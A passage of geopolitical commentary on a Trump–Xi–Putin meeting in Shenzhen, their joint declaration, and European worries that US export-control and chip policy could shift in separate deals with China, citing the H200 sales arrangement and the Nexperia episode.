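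On 19 November, four days after the San Francisco signing, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen. American officials had expected European governments to sign the declaration that week. Any that did so would have joined an effort to rely less on China while Trump was Xi's guest.

The leaders' joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear risks and the International Criminal Court. It does not mention AI, chips or critical minerals, so it is no evidence that Trump traded away anything his partners had been asked to protect. Europeans will have noticed, however, that the three leaders agreed the court must not abuse its jurisdiction, a complaint that puts Washington closer to Beijing and Moscow than to most of the EU.

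The more serious concern is what a later deal might include. CERRE found in April that European leaders worried that any aspect of US policy could change in an agreement with China. It also said it was unclear whether American export controls were meant to serve national security, raise revenue or support industry. Trump had given reason for that doubt on 8 December 2025, four days before the first Pax Silica summit, when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds.

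An American deal with China can also help Europe, as it did when shipments of Nexperia's chips resumed. But the Dutch had angered China the day after Washington published its ownership rule, and six weeks later Washington suspended the rule in its own deal with China. A government asked to replace a Chinese supplier at a higher price for ten or twenty years could reasonably want the United States to promise to consult it before changing course. The San Francisco signatories promised vigilance, but none of their working groups' subjects covers what happens when one signatory makes a separate deal with China.
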